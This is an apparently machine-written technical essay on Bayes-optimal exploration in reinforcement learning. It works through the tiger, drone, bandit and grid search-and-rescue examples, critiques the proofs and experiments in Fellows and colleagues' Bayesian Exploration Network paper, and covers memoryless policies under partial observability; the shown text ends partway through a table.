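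Arora and colleagues give a second example in which the informative action is not the least penalized way to pass the time. A drone starts in the middle of a nine-cell grid and looks for a car. Flying into the car's cell earns 100 points, any other step loses 1, and climbing to see the whole grid loses 2. The search ends once the drone has lost more than 5 points or visits the middle a second time. Suppose the car is equally likely to be in any of the eight outer cells and climbing does not count as a second visit. The average-value rule then scores a first step at 98 and climbing at 97.5, so the drone steps without climbing first. Climbing first does average 97.5, because the drone then flies straight to the car. A drone that never climbs averages about 72 at best, since it can visit only six of the eight outer cells before the search ends.

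They also prove a general result about such actions. The expected value of an observation is never negative, because the agent could always ignore it. If an action is useful only for its information, and that information raises expected reward by more than the action itself lowers it, a method that never takes the action falls short of the optimum by at least the difference.

### The published proof

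Fellows and colleagues use the tiger problem to argue that a family of model-free Bayesian learners can fail to be Bayes-optimal. Their Theorem 3.5 is about which policies these learners find, and their Corollary 3.6 contains the example. The example supports their main point, but the proofs of both results have problems.

The proof of the corollary compares posterior sampling with always listening, but it gives the return of posterior sampling as −27.5 when the correct value is −155. Opening the tiger's door first is worth −500 + 0.9 × 100 = −410, and the safe door is worth 100, so the average is −155. The proof mistakenly uses this average as the value of opening the tiger's door first, then averages it with 100 again. Always listening earns −10 and is itself far from optimal, so posterior sampling does worse than a poor policy, by a much wider margin than the proof states.

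The conclusion is less secure for the average-value rule. Fellows and colleagues first define their family of methods, QBRL, by that rule, which means choosing the action with the highest average Q-value. In the proof, however, they average the Q-values only for the two doors and leave out listening, which has the highest average of the three actions, at 89. The policy they evaluate is posterior sampling. The comparison agent in their tiger experiment also uses posterior sampling, opening a door at random and playing perfectly afterwards.

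The average-value rule falls only 2 points short of the Bayes-optimal policy in this game, and this gap depends on the hearing probabilities. If the missing 0.05 in the published figures means that the agent sometimes hears nothing, each sound raises the odds that the tiger is on that side by a factor of 8.5 instead of 5.7. Hearing two more sounds on one side than the other then gives a confidence of 0.986. This is above the threshold of 0.978, so the average-value rule opens a door at the same point as the Bayes-optimal agent, and both have a return of about 69.

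Fellows and colleagues also write that QBRL policies can be arbitrarily far from Bayes-optimal. Raising the penalty for meeting the tiger lowers the return of posterior sampling without limit, while always listening still earns −10. For the average-value rule, the gap can grow without limit only if the game is changed, for example by adding the free action "wait". If all rewards in that version are multiplied by a thousand, the rule still earns 0 and the Bayes-optimal policy earns about 61,900.

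Theorem 3.5 is harder to repair. It concerns policies that start with a rule for how to act in each environment and, at each step, mix the rule's instructions for the different environments in proportion to the posterior. According to the theorem, the best such policy, measured by expected return under the prior, mixes the optimal policies for the individual environments. At the start of the tiger game, that policy is posterior sampling.

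Always listening also belongs to this class, because the rule "listen if the tiger is on the left, and listen if it is on the right" is a valid starting point, and mixing its instructions gives "listen" every time. Always listening earns −10 and the mixture of optimal policies earns −155, so the mixture is not the best policy in the class. The corollary's proof uses this comparison to show that the mixture is not Bayes-optimal, but the comparison also appears to contradict the theorem.

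The problem seems to be in one step of the theorem's proof. Fellows and colleagues first show, correctly, that an agent told which environment it is in does best by following the optimal policy for that environment. They then replace it with an agent that has to act on its posterior, and state that the two produce the same distribution over histories.

In the tiger game they do not. Someone who is told where the tiger is never opens its door, while an agent that draws from its posterior opens it half of the time. For a given history, the probability that the informed agent takes action a, receives r and arrives in s′ is

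Σ p(M | h) π(a | s, M) p(r, s′ | s, a, M), summed over M

where π(a | s, M) is the probability that its policy for M takes a. For the uninformed agent, the probability is

[Σ p(M | h) π(a | s, M)] × [Σ p(M | h) p(r, s′ | s, a, M)]

The first expression, a sum of products, equals the second, a product of sums, if the policy is the same in every environment, as it is for always listening, but not in general. For example, the informed agent opens the left door on the first step and finds gold with probability 0.5, because the gold is on the left half of the time and the agent then always opens that door. For the uninformed agent, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Over the whole game, the informed agent's return is 100 and the uninformed agent's is −155.

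The theorem would hold if it ranked only informed agents, but an agent that does not know its environment cannot follow their policies. Fellows and colleagues separately prove that a model-free learner can be Bayes-optimal if it estimates Q(h,a) over histories, and that proof does not rely on this step. In their tiger experiment, such a learner came close to the Bayes-optimal return.

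## When an optimal rule must take belief as its input

The slot-machine player could store her whole past as counts of wins and losses, and the agent at the two doors could store it as a lead. These summaries work because each determines the agent's belief. In general, an agent that knows its observed state and its belief can forget the rest of its history and still act optimally. But if the best action in an observed state depends on the agent's belief, no rule that uses only the observed state can be optimal.

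### Belief as a summary of the past

The result goes back to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, on processes whose state the controller cannot fully see. An unknown environment is a special case. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes this case as a problem whose state is a pair made up of the physical state s, which the agent sees, and the environment M, which is hidden and never changes.

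Suppose two different histories have brought an agent to the same state s with the same belief b. The claim is that the best achievable return from here is the same in both cases, and so is the best action. The past can affect the future only through s and M, because in a given environment the next reward and state depend only on s and the action a. After either history, the agent therefore predicts the next reward r and state s′ with the same probabilities, Σ b(M) p(r, s′ | s, a, M). If it takes the same action and sees the same result, it also arrives at the same new belief:

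b′(M) ∝ p(r, s′ | s, a, M) b(M)

The rest is an induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the agent can do no better than take the action with the highest expected reward under b, which depends only on s and b. If the best return with n − 1 steps left depends only on the state and the belief, so does the best return with n steps left:

Vₙ(s,b) = max over a of E[ r + γ Vₙ₋₁(s′,b′) ]

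If play never ends, the rewards after step n add at most γⁿ times a constant. As games get longer, their values therefore approach a limit that also depends only on s and b.

*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011, first published in 2000) gives a general test for summaries of the history. A summary is good enough if it predicts the hidden state and the next observation as well as the complete history does. Belief about the present state fails this test when observations or actions arrive late. For example, someone steering a rover on Mars also has to remember the commands that have not reached it yet.

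Whether belief is enough also depends on the agent's goal. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives the Bellman recursion from three conditions, which concern how the environment changes, how rewards combine, and how the agent evaluates chance outcomes. Using belief as the state satisfies the first. For example, a player who wants to maximize her probability of winning at least two pulls out of three must also count her wins on the known machine, although they don't change her belief.

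*The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a LessWrong post, describes belief as a minimal summary, meaning that an agent cannot forget anything more without losing information about the world. An agent that only has to choose well can often forget more, as long as it still distinguishes beliefs that require different actions.

### Why free information never hurts on average

A complete plan π fixes what the agent does after every possible history. If its expected return in environment M is V^π(M), its expected return under the belief b is Σ b(M) V^π(M). With two environments, each plan's expected return is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The Bayes-optimal value V*(b) is the height of the highest line at b.

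The maximum of a set of straight lines is a convex function. To see this, let b be a mixture λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂ of two beliefs. Any plan's return at b is the same mixture of its returns at b₁ and b₂, so it is at most λV*(b₁) + (1 − λ)V*(b₂). The best plan at b has return V*(b), so V*(b) is also at most λV*(b₁) + (1 − λ)V*(b₂).

In the lunch problem, let p be the probability that the café is excellent. Only two plans matter. Eating in the canteen forever has value 60, and trying the café once and then going to the better place has value 100p + 56(1 − p) = 56 + 44p. The two values are equal at p = 1/11, so V* is flat up to that point and rises after it.

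Now suppose the agent receives a signal o before it acts, at no cost and with no other effect. Its belief becomes b_o. Averaged over the possible signals, the new belief equals the old one, because Σ P(o) P(M | o) = P(M). Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

Σ P(o) V*(b_o) ≥ V*( Σ P(o) b_o ) = V*(b)

Suppose a colleague tells the office worker whether the café is excellent and is right 90% of the time. The colleague recommends it with probability 0.26, and p then rises from 0.2 to 0.69. Otherwise p falls to 0.03, and she stays in the canteen. Her expected return rises from 64.8 to 66.9. If the colleague is right only 60% of the time, p becomes 0.27 after a recommendation and 0.14 otherwise. Both are above 1/11, so she tries the café whatever she hears, and her expected return stays at 64.8.

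The guarantee holds only on average. If the café is excellent and the colleague wrongly calls it poor, the worker gets 60 instead of 100. The guarantee also assumes that she judges the colleague's accuracy correctly. If she believes the colleague is right 90% of the time but the advice is actually a coin flip, she stays in the canteen half of the time and her average return falls to 62.4.

Åström treated convexity in a second report, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968). In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Smallwood and Sondik showed that with finitely many steps left, a finite number of linear pieces describes the value exactly. By Hauskrecht's formula, the number of pieces for a problem with three actions and two observations can grow from 3 after one step of the calculation to 27 after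 two and 2,187 after three, although an algorithm can often discard most of them.

### What a test pull is worth

Garrido-Merchán computes the exact value of information for a small bandit with three pulls. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the other has an unknown payout with a uniform prior.

A player who always pulls the known machine expects 1.5, and so does one who always pulls the new one. Suppose instead that she tries the new machine and uses the result. After a win, its expected payout is 2/3, so she stays, and the last two pulls are worth 4/3. After a loss, she switches to the known machine, and they are worth 1. Her expected total is

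0.5 + 0.5 × 4/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.667

The gain of 1/6 is the value of information. With two pulls instead of three, the gain is only 1/12, because she has one fewer pull in which to use what she learned.

In this example, the test pull doesn't lower the expected payout, because both machines have the same one. In the earlier problem it does, because the known machine pays 0.55.

These results apply to an agent acting alone. Garrido-Merchán points out that with several players, an action can also inform the others, which hurts the player who took it whenever the others can use what they learn.

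### An upper bound from the known environments

Convexity also limits how much an agent can hope for. No plan does better in environment M than the best policy for M, whose value is V*_M. Averaging over the belief gives

V*(b) ≤ Σ b(M) V*_M

The right-hand side is the return of an agent that is told the true environment before it starts. The office worker's bound is 68 and her Bayes-optimal return is 64.8, so no information could be worth more than 3.2 to her on the first day. In the game where the tiger stays in place, the bound is 100 and the Bayes-optimal return is 61.9.

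The average-value rule gives a tighter bound because it requires one action for the whole belief before assuming that all uncertainty disappears. The highest average value of any single action can't exceed the average of the highest values in each state. Hauskrecht's fast informed bound lies between this bound and the true value. It assumes that the agent knows the current hidden state but must rely on an ordinary observation at the next step. If the hidden state is an environment that never changes, knowing it now means knowing it permanently, so the two bounds are equal. In the tiger game both are 89. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) builds on Hauskrecht's bound to obtain tighter ones.

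An agent that chooses actions by an upper bound on their value may earn far less than that bound. This happens to an agent using the average-value rule in the tiger game when it can wait without penalty.

### Best on average and wrong everywhere

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the Bayes-optimal action can be one that is not best in any possible environment. Their example has two equally likely environments and three actions. "Stay" always gives 0. "Switch 1" gives 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and "switch 2" gives −2 in the first and 1 in the second.

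An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in expects −0.5 from either switch, so its best memoryless policy is to stay forever and earn 0. No combination of the optimal policies for the two environments can produce this behaviour, because neither policy ever stays.

The restriction to memoryless policies matters here because an agent with memory can try "switch 1" once, see the reward, and then take the right switch forever. With γ = 0.9, this strategy has an expected return of −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never stays. Staying is best for an agent with memory only if γ is below 1/3, when the discounted future rewards are too small to make up for the expected loss from the test.

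Listening for the tiger is the stronger example because it is never the best action for an agent that knows where the tiger is. A Bayes-optimal agent with full memory and γ = 0.9 still listens first, giving up reward in both environments because it does not know which one it is in.

### Two states that look alike

Hidden state can cause trouble even when it is only part of an environment. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that produce the same observation. The right action is A in one state and B in the other. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the agent start in either state with equal probability.

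An agent that always chooses A is right at most once. After that, it stays in the state where A is wrong and loses 1 on every step.

| Policy | Start where A is right | Start where B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −8 | −10 | −9 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with A | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Sees the state | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent with memory guesses its first action and then alternates between A and B. This works because the state after any step depends only on the last action. After A, the agent is always in the state where B is right, whether A moved it there or left it there. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state. After the first step it is certain of its state, and it needs to remember only its last action to know which state it is in.

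If an agent without memory chooses A with probability q, its expected return is −9(2q − 1)², which is highest at q = 0.5. The more the agent favours one action, the more time it spends in the state where that action is wrong. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but here the best memoryless policy is random.

Even the coin flip scores 9 points less than the agent with memory. If the rewards are R and −R instead of 1 and −1, all these figures are multiplied by R, so confusing just two states can make the loss arbitrarily large.

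Singh and colleagues also found that when states are hidden, there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every observation, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every state. In one of their examples, the agent has a choice at only one observation, and choosing action A more often there raises the value of one other observation and lowers the value of another. They recommend judging memoryless policies by average reward per step, which does not depend on the starting point.

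### What Q-learning converges to

A Q-learner that treats its observations as states keeps one estimate for A and one for B in this example. Singh and colleagues prove that such a learner's estimates converge with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The agent explores with a fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability.
- The hidden states form an ergodic chain under that policy, meaning that the long-run share of time in each state is positive and does not depend on the start.
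- The learning rates meet the usual requirements for Q-learning and never increase.

The limit solves an equation that averages over the hidden states s behind each observation x:

Q(x,a) = Σ P(s | x, a) [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(x′ | s, a) max Q(x′,a′) ]

The outer sum is over hidden states, the inner sum is over next observations, and the maximum is over the next action a′. P(s | x, a) is the long-run probability of s when the agent sees x and takes a. This probability depends on how the agent explores, so the estimates do too, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process.

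Suppose the learner explores by choosing A 60% of the time. It then spends 60% of its time in the state where B is right, so A gives −0.2 on average and B gives 0.2. The estimates converge to 1.6 for A and 2 for B, so B appears better, but always choosing B earns −9 points. If the learner had chosen B 60% of the time, its estimate for A would have been higher than its estimate for B.

An epsilon-greedy learner changes its exploration policy as its estimates change, so the theorem does not cover it. In this example, it never settles on one action. While it favours B, it is mostly in the state where B is wrong, so B's estimate falls until it drops below A's. The learner then favours A, and A's estimate falls in the same way.

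Later work confirms that exploration affects the result. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) studies Q-learning with an extra term that smooths the choice of action. In 25 runs of 100,000 steps, with exploration alternating between two rules, the estimates converged to the limits that theory predicted, and those limits depended on the exploration rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) finds that Q-learning may not converge when it approximates values with a function of features, because the exploring agent and the greedy agent spend their time in different situations. Its convergence condition suggests keeping exploration close to greedy choice, which is a problem for an agent that must gather information.

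In the two-state example, a Q-learner can tell the two states apart if it also receives its last action as input. Its estimates then converge to 10 for switching actions and 8 for repeating the last one, and it learns to alternate while remaining model-free.

However, a better input does not guarantee good learning. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) distinguishes the loss caused by a poor set of policies from the loss caused by failing to find the best policy in that set. In the two-state example, dropping memory lowers the best possible return from 9 to 0, and settling on one action lowers the return by another 9 points, to −9.

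Gözel studied a controller that keeps a quantity near zero against a force it cannot observe. The best memoryless policy incurs a penalty only 10.4% higher than that of the best controller with memory. The learner is an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates values and an actor adjusts the policy. Its average update is zero only at a policy whose penalty is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy. In all six runs that started at the best memoryless policy, the learner drifted away from it.

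The critic causes the drift. It cannot attribute the lasting swings to the hidden force, so it greatly overestimates how bad it is to be away from zero, and the actor overcorrects. In Gözel's experiments, giving the agent memory did not help, but having it look further ahead before relying on its own estimates did. Memory could recover at most the 10.4% in this problem, where most of the loss came from the learning rule, and Gözel does not claim that memory is useless in general.

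### When ignoring belief costs nothing

An agent can ignore its belief if one policy is optimal in every environment it thinks possible, as Ghosh and colleagues note. Such a policy achieves V*_M in every M, so its average equals the upper bound and no other policy can beat it. For example, if the office worker knows that every café in town is worse than the canteen, it doesn't matter how bad each one is.

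A policy can be optimal in almost every environment without being Bayes-optimal. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in environments with total probability 0.99, and −200 per step in the rest. Always taking it is optimal with probability 0.99, but its expected reward is −1.01 per step. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar case to show that such a policy can do worse than choosing at random.

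In two other cases, the agent can ignore how its belief will change, although it still needs its present belief to choose an action. The first is when one step remains. The agent cannot use anything it learns from that step, so it should take the action with the highest expected reward under its belief, as the player with one pull left does.

The other condition is that the agent's actions affect neither the state nor what it observes. Someone who bets each morning on whether it will rain sees the weather whichever way she bets. The future term in the Bellman equation is then the same for every action, so the actions differ only in immediate expected reward. The average-value rule and frozen-belief planning are both exactly optimal here. The two symmetric coins meet a weaker condition with the same result, because the choice of coin affects what the player sees but not how much she learns.

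## A grid with hidden victims and hazards

In the tiger problem, the agent has two environments to tell apart, and a designer can work out its belief by hand. Fellows and colleagues also built a larger game, search and rescue, to test whether neural networks can learn when to listen without being given a belief worked out by hand.

The agent starts in the middle of a 7 by 7 grid with 28 doors around the edge. Four doors hide victims, eight hide hazards and sixteen hide nothing. Walking gives no reward. If the agent tries to step off the grid, it opens the door there. It receives a reward of 10 for finding a victim, who then leaves the game, and −100 for finding a hazard, which stays where it is.

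Listening gives a reward of −1 and returns one number for each victim and hazard. Each number is about exp(−d²/7) multiplied by random noise, where d is the distance from the agent. A victim behind a door gives a reading of about 0.87 from the square next to the door. From the middle of the grid, a victim behind the central door of any side gives about 0.10. A reading indicates distance but not direction, so the agent has to combine readings from several squares.

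Opening a door at random gives an average reward of (4 × 10 − 8 × 100)/28 = −27.1. Ignoring the information gained, opening a door is worthwhile only if it is more than ten times as likely to hide a victim as a hazard. At the start, a door is half as likely to hide a victim as a hazard. The penalty for one hazard is also larger than the total reward for all four victims.

The shortcuts from the tiger game do badly here. Listening is never the best action for an agent that knows the layout, so an agent using posterior sampling never listens. It opens doors until it has found all four victims. It has a four in five chance of hitting each hazard before it finds the last victim, so it hits 6.4 hazards on average and ends with about −600. Under the average-value rule, walking is like the free action "wait". If γ is close to 1, an agent following this rule walks around forever and earns 0.

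There are about 15 billion ways to place the victims and hazards, so an agent cannot simply list the possible environments and plan over them.

### The competitors

Fellows and colleagues compared their learner, the Bayesian Exploration Network (BEN), with two others. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free method that directly adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. They gave PPO a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, so its policy could depend on the history. PPO does not represent its uncertainty about the environment.

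The other was BootDQN with prior functions, from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018). It builds on DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. BootDQN trains several such networks at once, each on its own random half of the experience. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random and follows its values until the episode ends. This approximates posterior sampling by treating the set of networks as a belief about the Q-values.

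The prior functions keep the networks from agreeing too early. Each prediction is the sum of a trained network and a second, random network that never changes. Training makes the sums agree where there is data, and elsewhere the random networks keep them apart. Without the random networks, trained networks that have never seen a reward may all predict zero everywhere, so the agent has no reason to explore. Osband and colleagues show that the method matches exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise. With dropout, the spread of predictions stays the same whether the agent sees the same data once or a thousand times, when it should shrink.

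### Three amounts of prior knowledge

In the first setting, the agents knew nothing about the grid in advance. The game restarted with a new random layout every 245 steps. At each restart, BEN reset its belief but kept its Q-network, so it could reuse knowledge that applied to every layout, such as what the readings mean. BEN learned to listen, but BootDQN never did, although it earned more reward than recurrent PPO.

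In the second setting, Fellows and colleagues first showed BEN examples of how walking works and the average reward for opening a random door. BEN spent the early episodes learning how the readings relate to positions, and in later episodes it found all the victims immediately.

In the third setting, the agent had one episode in a new layout, after training in simulations of related layouts that included the effect of listening. The paper compared BEN with a version whose Q-network sees only the current state and action. Over seven runs, both versions saved a similar number of victims, but the version without history hit about ten times as many hazards. The paper's main text describes BEN as avoiding all hazards, but if the other version hit ten times as many, BEN must have hit some in at least one run.

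Fellows and colleagues attribute BootDQN's failure to their result that a mixture of the optimal policies for known environments can be far from Bayes-optimal. The state includes the latest readings, though, so even a memoryless policy could listen next to a door and open it if a victim's reading is high. If the noise is small, this should earn more than never listening, so BootDQN probably also failed to find a good policy that its networks could express.

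### A belief about targets

Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′). The Bellman operator takes a set of Q-values and returns the average target for every state and action. The best Q-values are the ones it leaves unchanged. An agent that doesn't know its environment doesn't know this operator either, but can have a prior over possible operators and update that prior from experience.

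For the office worker, the target for a first lunch at the café is 100 if the café is excellent and 56 if it is poor. Suppose she has no opinion about meals and believes only that the target is 100 with probability 0.2 and 56 with probability 0.8. Her average target is 64.8, which is the Bayes-optimal value of trying the café.

Theorem 3.2 of Fellows and colleagues generalizes this to any Q-function over histories. Averaging the Q-function's targets under a belief about targets gives the same number as averaging over rewards and next states under a belief about environments. This is because the target is a function of the reward and the next state, and the mean of a function is the same whether one averages over its inputs or its outputs. If the learner finds Q-values that equal their average targets, those values satisfy the Bellman equation over histories. An agent that always takes the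 action with the highest such value is Bayes-optimal for its prior.

The Q-function has to take the history as input so that the café can have one value before the first visit and another after it.

Predicting targets can also take less data than predicting states, because a target is one number and a state in the grid consists of 14. Fellows and colleagues cite a calculation that one standard way of estimating a distribution needs 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten to reach a given accuracy.

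The posterior over Bellman operators comes from *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021), also led by Fellows. Earlier model-free Bayesian methods aimed for a posterior over Q-functions but trained on targets built from their own estimates, so it was unclear what their posterior described. The 2021 paper shows that it describes Bellman operators, and that with enough data it concentrates on the true one, or the closest one the learner can represent.

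### What the proof leaves out

The averaging step in Theorem 3.2 is valid, but the theorem assumes that the learner can update its belief from past targets alone. This assumption fails in the tiger game. After the first sound, the agent's best value is 69.9 whichever side the sound came from, so the target is always −1 + 0.9 × 69.9 = 61.9. The target therefore gives no information about where the tiger is. A belief updated only from targets stays at 0.5, when the sound should have moved it to 0.85. The learner would value opening the safer door at −155 instead of 23.5.

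The theorem holds if the learner updates its belief on the full history, or if the targets carry all the information about the environment that the rewards and states do. In their tiger experiment, Fellows and colleagues met the first condition by computing the exact posterior from the number of sounds on each side. They also hand-coded the part that models chance, using the known probabilities. The experiment therefore tested only whether the Q-network could find the right values given a correct belief. With 20 training steps, the network came close to the Bayes-optimal return.

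### Three networks

In the grid, BEN had to learn all of this, and it used three networks.

The recurrent Q-network reads the latest reward, state and action, updates its summary of the history, and outputs Q(h,a).

The second network models chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't reduce. It turns random noise into simulated targets for a given history and action. Fellows and colleagues used a normalizing flow, an invertible function that can reshape a bell curve into almost any distribution. A bell curve itself can fit the targets badly. The café's target, for example, is always 100 or 56, never its average of 64.8. A learner that assumes the wrong distribution will also draw wrong conclusions from the targets it sees.

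The third network represents epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. It is another normalizing flow that produces candidate parameter settings for the chance network. Each setting is one hypothesis about the Bellman operator, and training moves the distribution of settings towards the posterior.

Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(h,a). It needs no random exploration, because the Q-values are meant to include the value of information.
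2. It adds the result to its history and trains the epistemic network for several steps, so that its belief fits the targets seen so far.
3. It moves the Q-network one step towards the average target under that belief.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times before acting again.

Before the first action, the agent trains its Q-network the same way, but with the prior in place of the posterior. The error in step 3 is the square of an average. Squaring the error from one random draw would also penalize the spread of the targets, so the algorithm multiplies the errors from two independent draws.

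The chance network also receives the summary of the history, so what the agent has heard can affect the network's predictions even if the targets don't reveal it. This may be how BEN avoids the problem with the proof.

### History or uncertainty

BEN differs from ordinary deep Q-learning in that its values depend on the history and that it models its uncertainty about the Bellman operator.

| Learner | Uses history | Models epistemic uncertainty | Result |
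|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | Yes | No | Earned less than BootDQN |
| BootDQN with prior functions | No | Yes | Never learned to listen |
| BEN without history | No | Yes | About ten times as many hazards as BEN |
| BEN | Yes | Yes | Learned to listen |

The last two rows are a fair test of the effect of history, because the two versions differ only in whether they use it. Fellows and colleagues present the version without history as an ideal case of the average-value rule. But an agent following that rule would move around this grid without hitting anything, and under their own classification a learner with a single function Q(s,a) belongs with frozen-belief planning. The comparison shows what a learner loses when its values don't depend on history, but it is weak evidence about the average-value rule.

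No two methods in the table differ only in whether they model epistemic uncertainty. Recurrent PPO does not model it, but it also learns a policy instead of Q-values and differs from BEN in many other ways. Fellows and colleagues ran two further experiments on BEN in the one-episode setting. In the first, they varied the chance network from one to four layers, and two worked best. They conclude that one layer could not represent the chance in the environment, and that four allowed too many hypotheses for the training available. In the second, they reduced the training before the episode, and returns fell.

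Neither experiment removed the epistemic network. A direct test would keep the recurrent Q-network and the chance network but replace the posterior with a single best guess. Without that test, it is unclear how much of BEN's success comes from its model of uncertainty rather than from a recurrent Q-network with useful prior training.

### What BEN needs to be given

Fellows and colleagues call a Bayesian method model-free if its prior is over Bellman operators and model-based if its prior is over transitions and rewards. BEN also fits the definition in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review that calls a Bayesian method model-free if it learns without a transition model. It fits less easily under *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where model-free algorithms skip model estimation, because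 BEN estimates a model, though one that predicts targets instead of states.

Its prior training also uses known transitions, such as the rules for walking. The algorithm can compute targets from these transitions and known rewards. The hand-written part of the tiger experiment also came from known transition probabilities.

This matters for the argument against the main alternative, meta-learning, which trains an agent across many environments drawn from the prior. Fellows and colleagues object that designers usually can't specify that distribution for the real world. BEN needs less, because it can learn from simulations that only resemble the final task, and in the first setting it had no pretraining. But its best result, solving a new layout in one episode, came after training in random simulated layouts. In the first two settings, its Q-network also learned across a stream of random layouts.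 These experiments therefore don't show that BEN can do well without many related environments to learn from.

The theory guarantees a Bayes-optimal policy only if training runs to completion for every history, which is infeasible even in a grid with five actions. Fellows and colleagues could compare BEN with the exact optimum in the tiger game but only with other learners in the grid, so it is unknown how close BEN came to the optimum there.

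BEN also depends on a good approximation of the posterior, as do simpler Bayesian methods. *Priors Matter* (2025) explains that methods that explore by optimism, choosing the action with the highest plausible value, waste time on poor actions if their uncertainty is too large. If it is too small, they may never try the best action, which is worse.

### Work since 2024

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the grid experiment. Recent work has mostly kept only one of BEN's two changes.

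Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, model uncertainty over values with policies that see only the current state. They describe earlier deep methods of this kind as brittle and identify a fault that also affects prior functions. If each prediction is a trainable network plus a fixed random function g, the trainable part learns as though the reward were

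r + γ g(s′,a′) − g(s,a)

The two added terms are unrelated to the true reward, so they act as noise that spreads through the value estimates. Diaz-Bone and colleagues train separate networks for reward and uncertainty, and their model-free algorithm DEVOTE outperformed strong model-free and model-based methods on exploration and control tasks. DEVOTE gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. As with information-directed sampling on the slot machines, the bonus does not depend on whether the agent can use what it finds.

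*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) replaces BootDQN's set of separate networks with a different approximate posterior. Its agent still draws one Q-function and follows it for a whole episode, so the agent has the same reason as BootDQN not to listen.

Other researchers keep the Bayes-adaptive problem but learn a model of the environment. de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) combine learned beliefs with planning and meta-learning in *VariBASed*, and report that it uses data and computing time more efficiently than earlier methods. *EUBRL* (2025) freezes the belief during planning. Among Bayesian algorithms, the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers only model-based ones.

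Fellows has also moved to model-based methods. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must learn from a fixed dataset before they act. Its method, SOReL, learns an approximate posterior over environments from the data, then trains a recurrent policy across environments sampled from that posterior, for example with PPO. This partly answers the objection to meta-learning, because the distribution of environments comes from the data. SOReL also uses recurrent PPO, which did worse than BootDQN in the grid, to approximate a Bayes-optimal policy. However, the main test of whether SOReL can predict its own performance sets the history to zero to match a competing method, so it does not measure what memory adds.

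## Guessing the label of an image never seen before

BEN solved a new grid layout after training on many others. Many learning agents are likewise trained in some situations and tested in new ones. Ghosh and colleagues built such a task, in which a standard learner gets stuck even though it sees everything it needs.

At the start of each episode, the agent receives a picture from FashionMNIST, a standard collection of clothing photographs with ten possible labels, and guesses the label. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. The picture determines the label, so nothing is hidden and the best policy is to name the correct label at once.

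Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. To rule out poor exploration as a cause of failure, they filled its memory in advance with the result of every possible guess for every training picture. When the agent's first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out, because the picture stayed the same and so did the Q-values.

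They compared this agent with two variants. One makes the same first guess as the DQN agent and then guesses at random. The other uses a classifier trained on the same pictures and tries each label once, from most to least likely. All three do equally well on the training pictures, but both variants do better on new ones.

Suppose the trained agent's first guess is right on 90% of new pictures. If it keeps repeating that guess, it loses 20 on each of the other pictures, an average loss of 2 per picture. Switching to random guesses after the first would lower the average loss to 0.88. An agent that ignores the picture and always guesses at random loses 7.9 on average, so the trained agent does worse than random guessing if its first guess is right less than about 60% of the time.

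### The best rule with and without memory

Suppose there are only three labels, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it always guesses the most likely label, half of the time it is right on the first guess, and otherwise it is wrong 20 times, so it loses 10 on average.

A memoryless policy can avoid this by choosing at random. If it picks label y with probability π(y) on every guess and y is correct, it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. Its expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

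Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1, summed over y

where p(y) is the agent's belief. Ghosh and colleagues show that this is lowest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Here that means probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and an average loss of 1.90.

Picking labels in proportion to the beliefs themselves makes every term in the sum 1, so the average loss is 2. Choosing each label a third of the time, which ignores the beliefs, gives the same average loss.

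An agent with memory can do much better by ruling out labels it has already guessed wrong. It guesses the most likely label first, then the second most likely, then the third, and loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 on average. No other order does better, because this one makes the longest waits the least likely.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 10 |
| Random, in proportion to the beliefs | 2 |
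| Random, in proportion to their square roots | 1.90 |
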